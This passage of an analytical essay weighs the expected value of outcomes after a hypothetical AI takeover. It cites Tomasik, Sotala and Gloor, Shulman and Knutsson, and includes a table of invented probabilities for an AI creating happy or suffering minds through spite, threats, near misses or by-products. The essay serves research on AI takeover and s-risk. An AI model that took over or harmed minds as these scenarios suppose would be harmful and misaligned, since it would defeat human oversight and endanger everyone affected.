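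Tomasik also offers a calculation for someone who only wants to reduce suffering. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that it could. An AI that shares this aim can remove at most that millionth, whereas an AI mistakenly given the opposite aim would create nearly all the rest. If the chance of such a reversal is more than about one in a million, trying to make AIs care about suffering does more harm than good. Tomasik doesn't endorse this conclusion, because he thinks people who care about suffering also research how to avoid such mistakes. The calculation matters less to anyone who also values happiness, because an AI with the intended goals could then create a great deal of good.

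He also isn't sure that near misses are worse overall than indifference. An AI with almost human values might at least know to avoid physical torture and animals being eaten alive, while an indifferent AI would have no such inhibition. In many near misses, the AI might also have a distorted idea of what a mind is, and so create few minds that could feel anything. These are good reasons not to prefer an indifferent AI just because it has no interest in people.

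Developers might be able to avoid the worst mistakes without solving the whole problem. Sotala and Gloor describe Yudkowsky's proposal never to give an AI a complete description of human values. If a fault then reversed the AI's goal, it wouldn't know enough to work out what humans would hate most. But this conflicts with the usual approach of training AIs on as much human writing as possible, from which they can learn what people fear as easily as what they want.

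### Do pain and pleasure take equal energy?

In 2012, Shulman asked whether an AI could produce as much pleasure as pain from the same energy. He compared hedonium with "dolorium", its counterpart for pain. Without evidence either way, he expected the two to be equally efficient.

Sotala and Gloor explain that this would be reassuring because many people want to create happiness and hardly anyone wants to create pain for its own sake. If both take the same energy, even a weak preference for happiness across many civilisations would produce more happiness than suffering. The main exception they see is a single power without compassion that prevents anyone from creating hedonium. An AI takeover would come close to this, so Shulman's argument is much less reassuring about a misaligned AI than about humanity.

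Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares asking whether pleasure or pain uses less energy to asking the same of fear and pride. Answering that would require deciding how much fear equals how much pride. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in feeling that a mind can notice. But a machine could notice a great many such differences without suffering severely, so the count might not measure what matters. Knutsson adds that even if pleasure and pain were equally efficient to produce once the hardware was running, machines that produced pain might be easier to build.

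His objection is strong, but it counts equally against anyone who claims that pain takes fewer resources to produce than pleasure. Evidence about humans doesn't settle the matter, because an AI that designed the minds it created could remove or reverse any difference found in ours. Psychologists find that bad events usually affect people more than good ones. On average, people soon get used to a marriage or a new job but never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce.

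The limits of pleasure and suffering might still be unequal. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* considers the view that people mostly act to satisfy needs and desires, not to reach positive pleasure. If that is right, there may be nothing better than being perfectly content, and the worst suffering could be much further from contentment than any pleasure is. People who have felt intense joy may find this hard to believe, but it is a possible reason to give suffering more weight.

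### Working out the expected value

Suppose an AI has taken over and can use a billionth of its resources in one of three ways. Giving minds good lives counts as +1. Making minds suffer counts as −w, where w is how much more the suffering matters than the happiness. Any use that involves no minds counts as 0. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| What the AI does with the billionth | Chance | Value |
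|---|---|---|
| Gives minds good lives | 30% | +1 |
| Makes them suffer out of spite | 1% | −w |
| Makes them suffer to carry out a threat | 1% | −w |
| Makes them suffer through a near miss | 1% | −w |
| Uses it for something without minds | 67% | 0 |

The expected value is 0.30 − 0.03w, where w is the weight of suffering relative to happiness. It is +0.27 if the two count equally (w = 1), +0.15 at w = 5, zero at w = 10, and −2.7 at w = 100. The sign changes at w = 10 because good lives are ten times as likely as suffering.

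w depends on how much pain or pleasure a joule can produce and on how much each matters morally. If a joule can produce twice as much pain as pleasure, and someone thinks a unit of pain matters five times as much as a unit of pleasure, then w is 10. Althaus and Gloor call the moral part a person's normative exchange rate, meaning how much happiness would make up for a given amount of suffering. They report that some prominent people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering, which they consider far too confident. That estimate was also for the future in general, and there is less reason to expect such a ratio after a takeover.

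Some people would reject any exchange rate. Sotala and Gloor describe the view that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. On that view, even a tiny chance of torture makes the gamble bad. Others value making existing people happy but not creating new happy people. They would count the suffering of both the 8 billion people alive today and new digital minds, but the good lives of only those alive today. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, would set the moral part at 1.

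A person can ask the same question about their own life. Suppose they must choose between certain death and a gamble with a 30 percent chance of a long and happy life, a 3 percent chance of equally long torment and a 67 percent chance of death. Anyone who would want more than ten happy years to make up for one year of torment should prefer certain death. The commenter who might prefer to be killed by the AI was making this kind of choice.

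#### When the amounts are unequal

The table assumes that kindness and cruelty would use the same resources, but they might not. A kind AI may be satisfied once 8 billion people live well, and a cruel AI that only wants revenge on those people would also need little. But a cruel AI that wants as much suffering as possible could use its whole billionth to run 10³⁷ suffering minds. A one-in-a-billion chance of that gives an expected 10²⁸ suffering minds, compared with 2.4 billion happy people from a 30 percent chance of kindness. The expected value would then be negative even if suffering and happiness counted equally. It could become positive again if a kind AI might also fill its share with happy minds.

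By-products can change the result as much. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance that a millionth of the AI's resources goes to suffering workers, and the same chance that it goes to happy ones. A millionth is a thousand billionths, so these possibilities add 5 − 5w, and the total becomes

5.30 − 5.03w

When w is 1, the by-products cancel out and the result is still +0.27. But the result now turns negative when w exceeds about 1.05, instead of 10, so someone who gives suffering a tenth more weight than happiness would get a negative answer. By-products therefore matter more than the small utopia for anyone who doesn't weigh suffering and happiness almost equally, unless happy workers are more likely than suffering ones.

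All of this depends on guesses. DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents want things other than suffering. Althaus and Gloor argue that there are many possible routes to s-risks, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. Ten independent routes with a 1 percent chance each would give about a 10 percent chance of at least one. But happiness could also come about in many ways, so the number of routes doesn't show whether happiness or suffering is more likely.

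The answer also depends on what a slightly caring AI is compared with. An indifferent AI would create by-products too, and an AI could be spiteful whether or not it also had some kindness. If the risks from by-products, spite and threats would be the same either way, a little caring adds the 30 percent chance of good lives and the 1 percent chance of a near miss. Together these are worth 0.30 − 0.01w, which is positive as long as suffering counts less than 30 times as much as happiness. However, someone deciding whether to risk a takeover at all also has to count the by-products, spite and threats.
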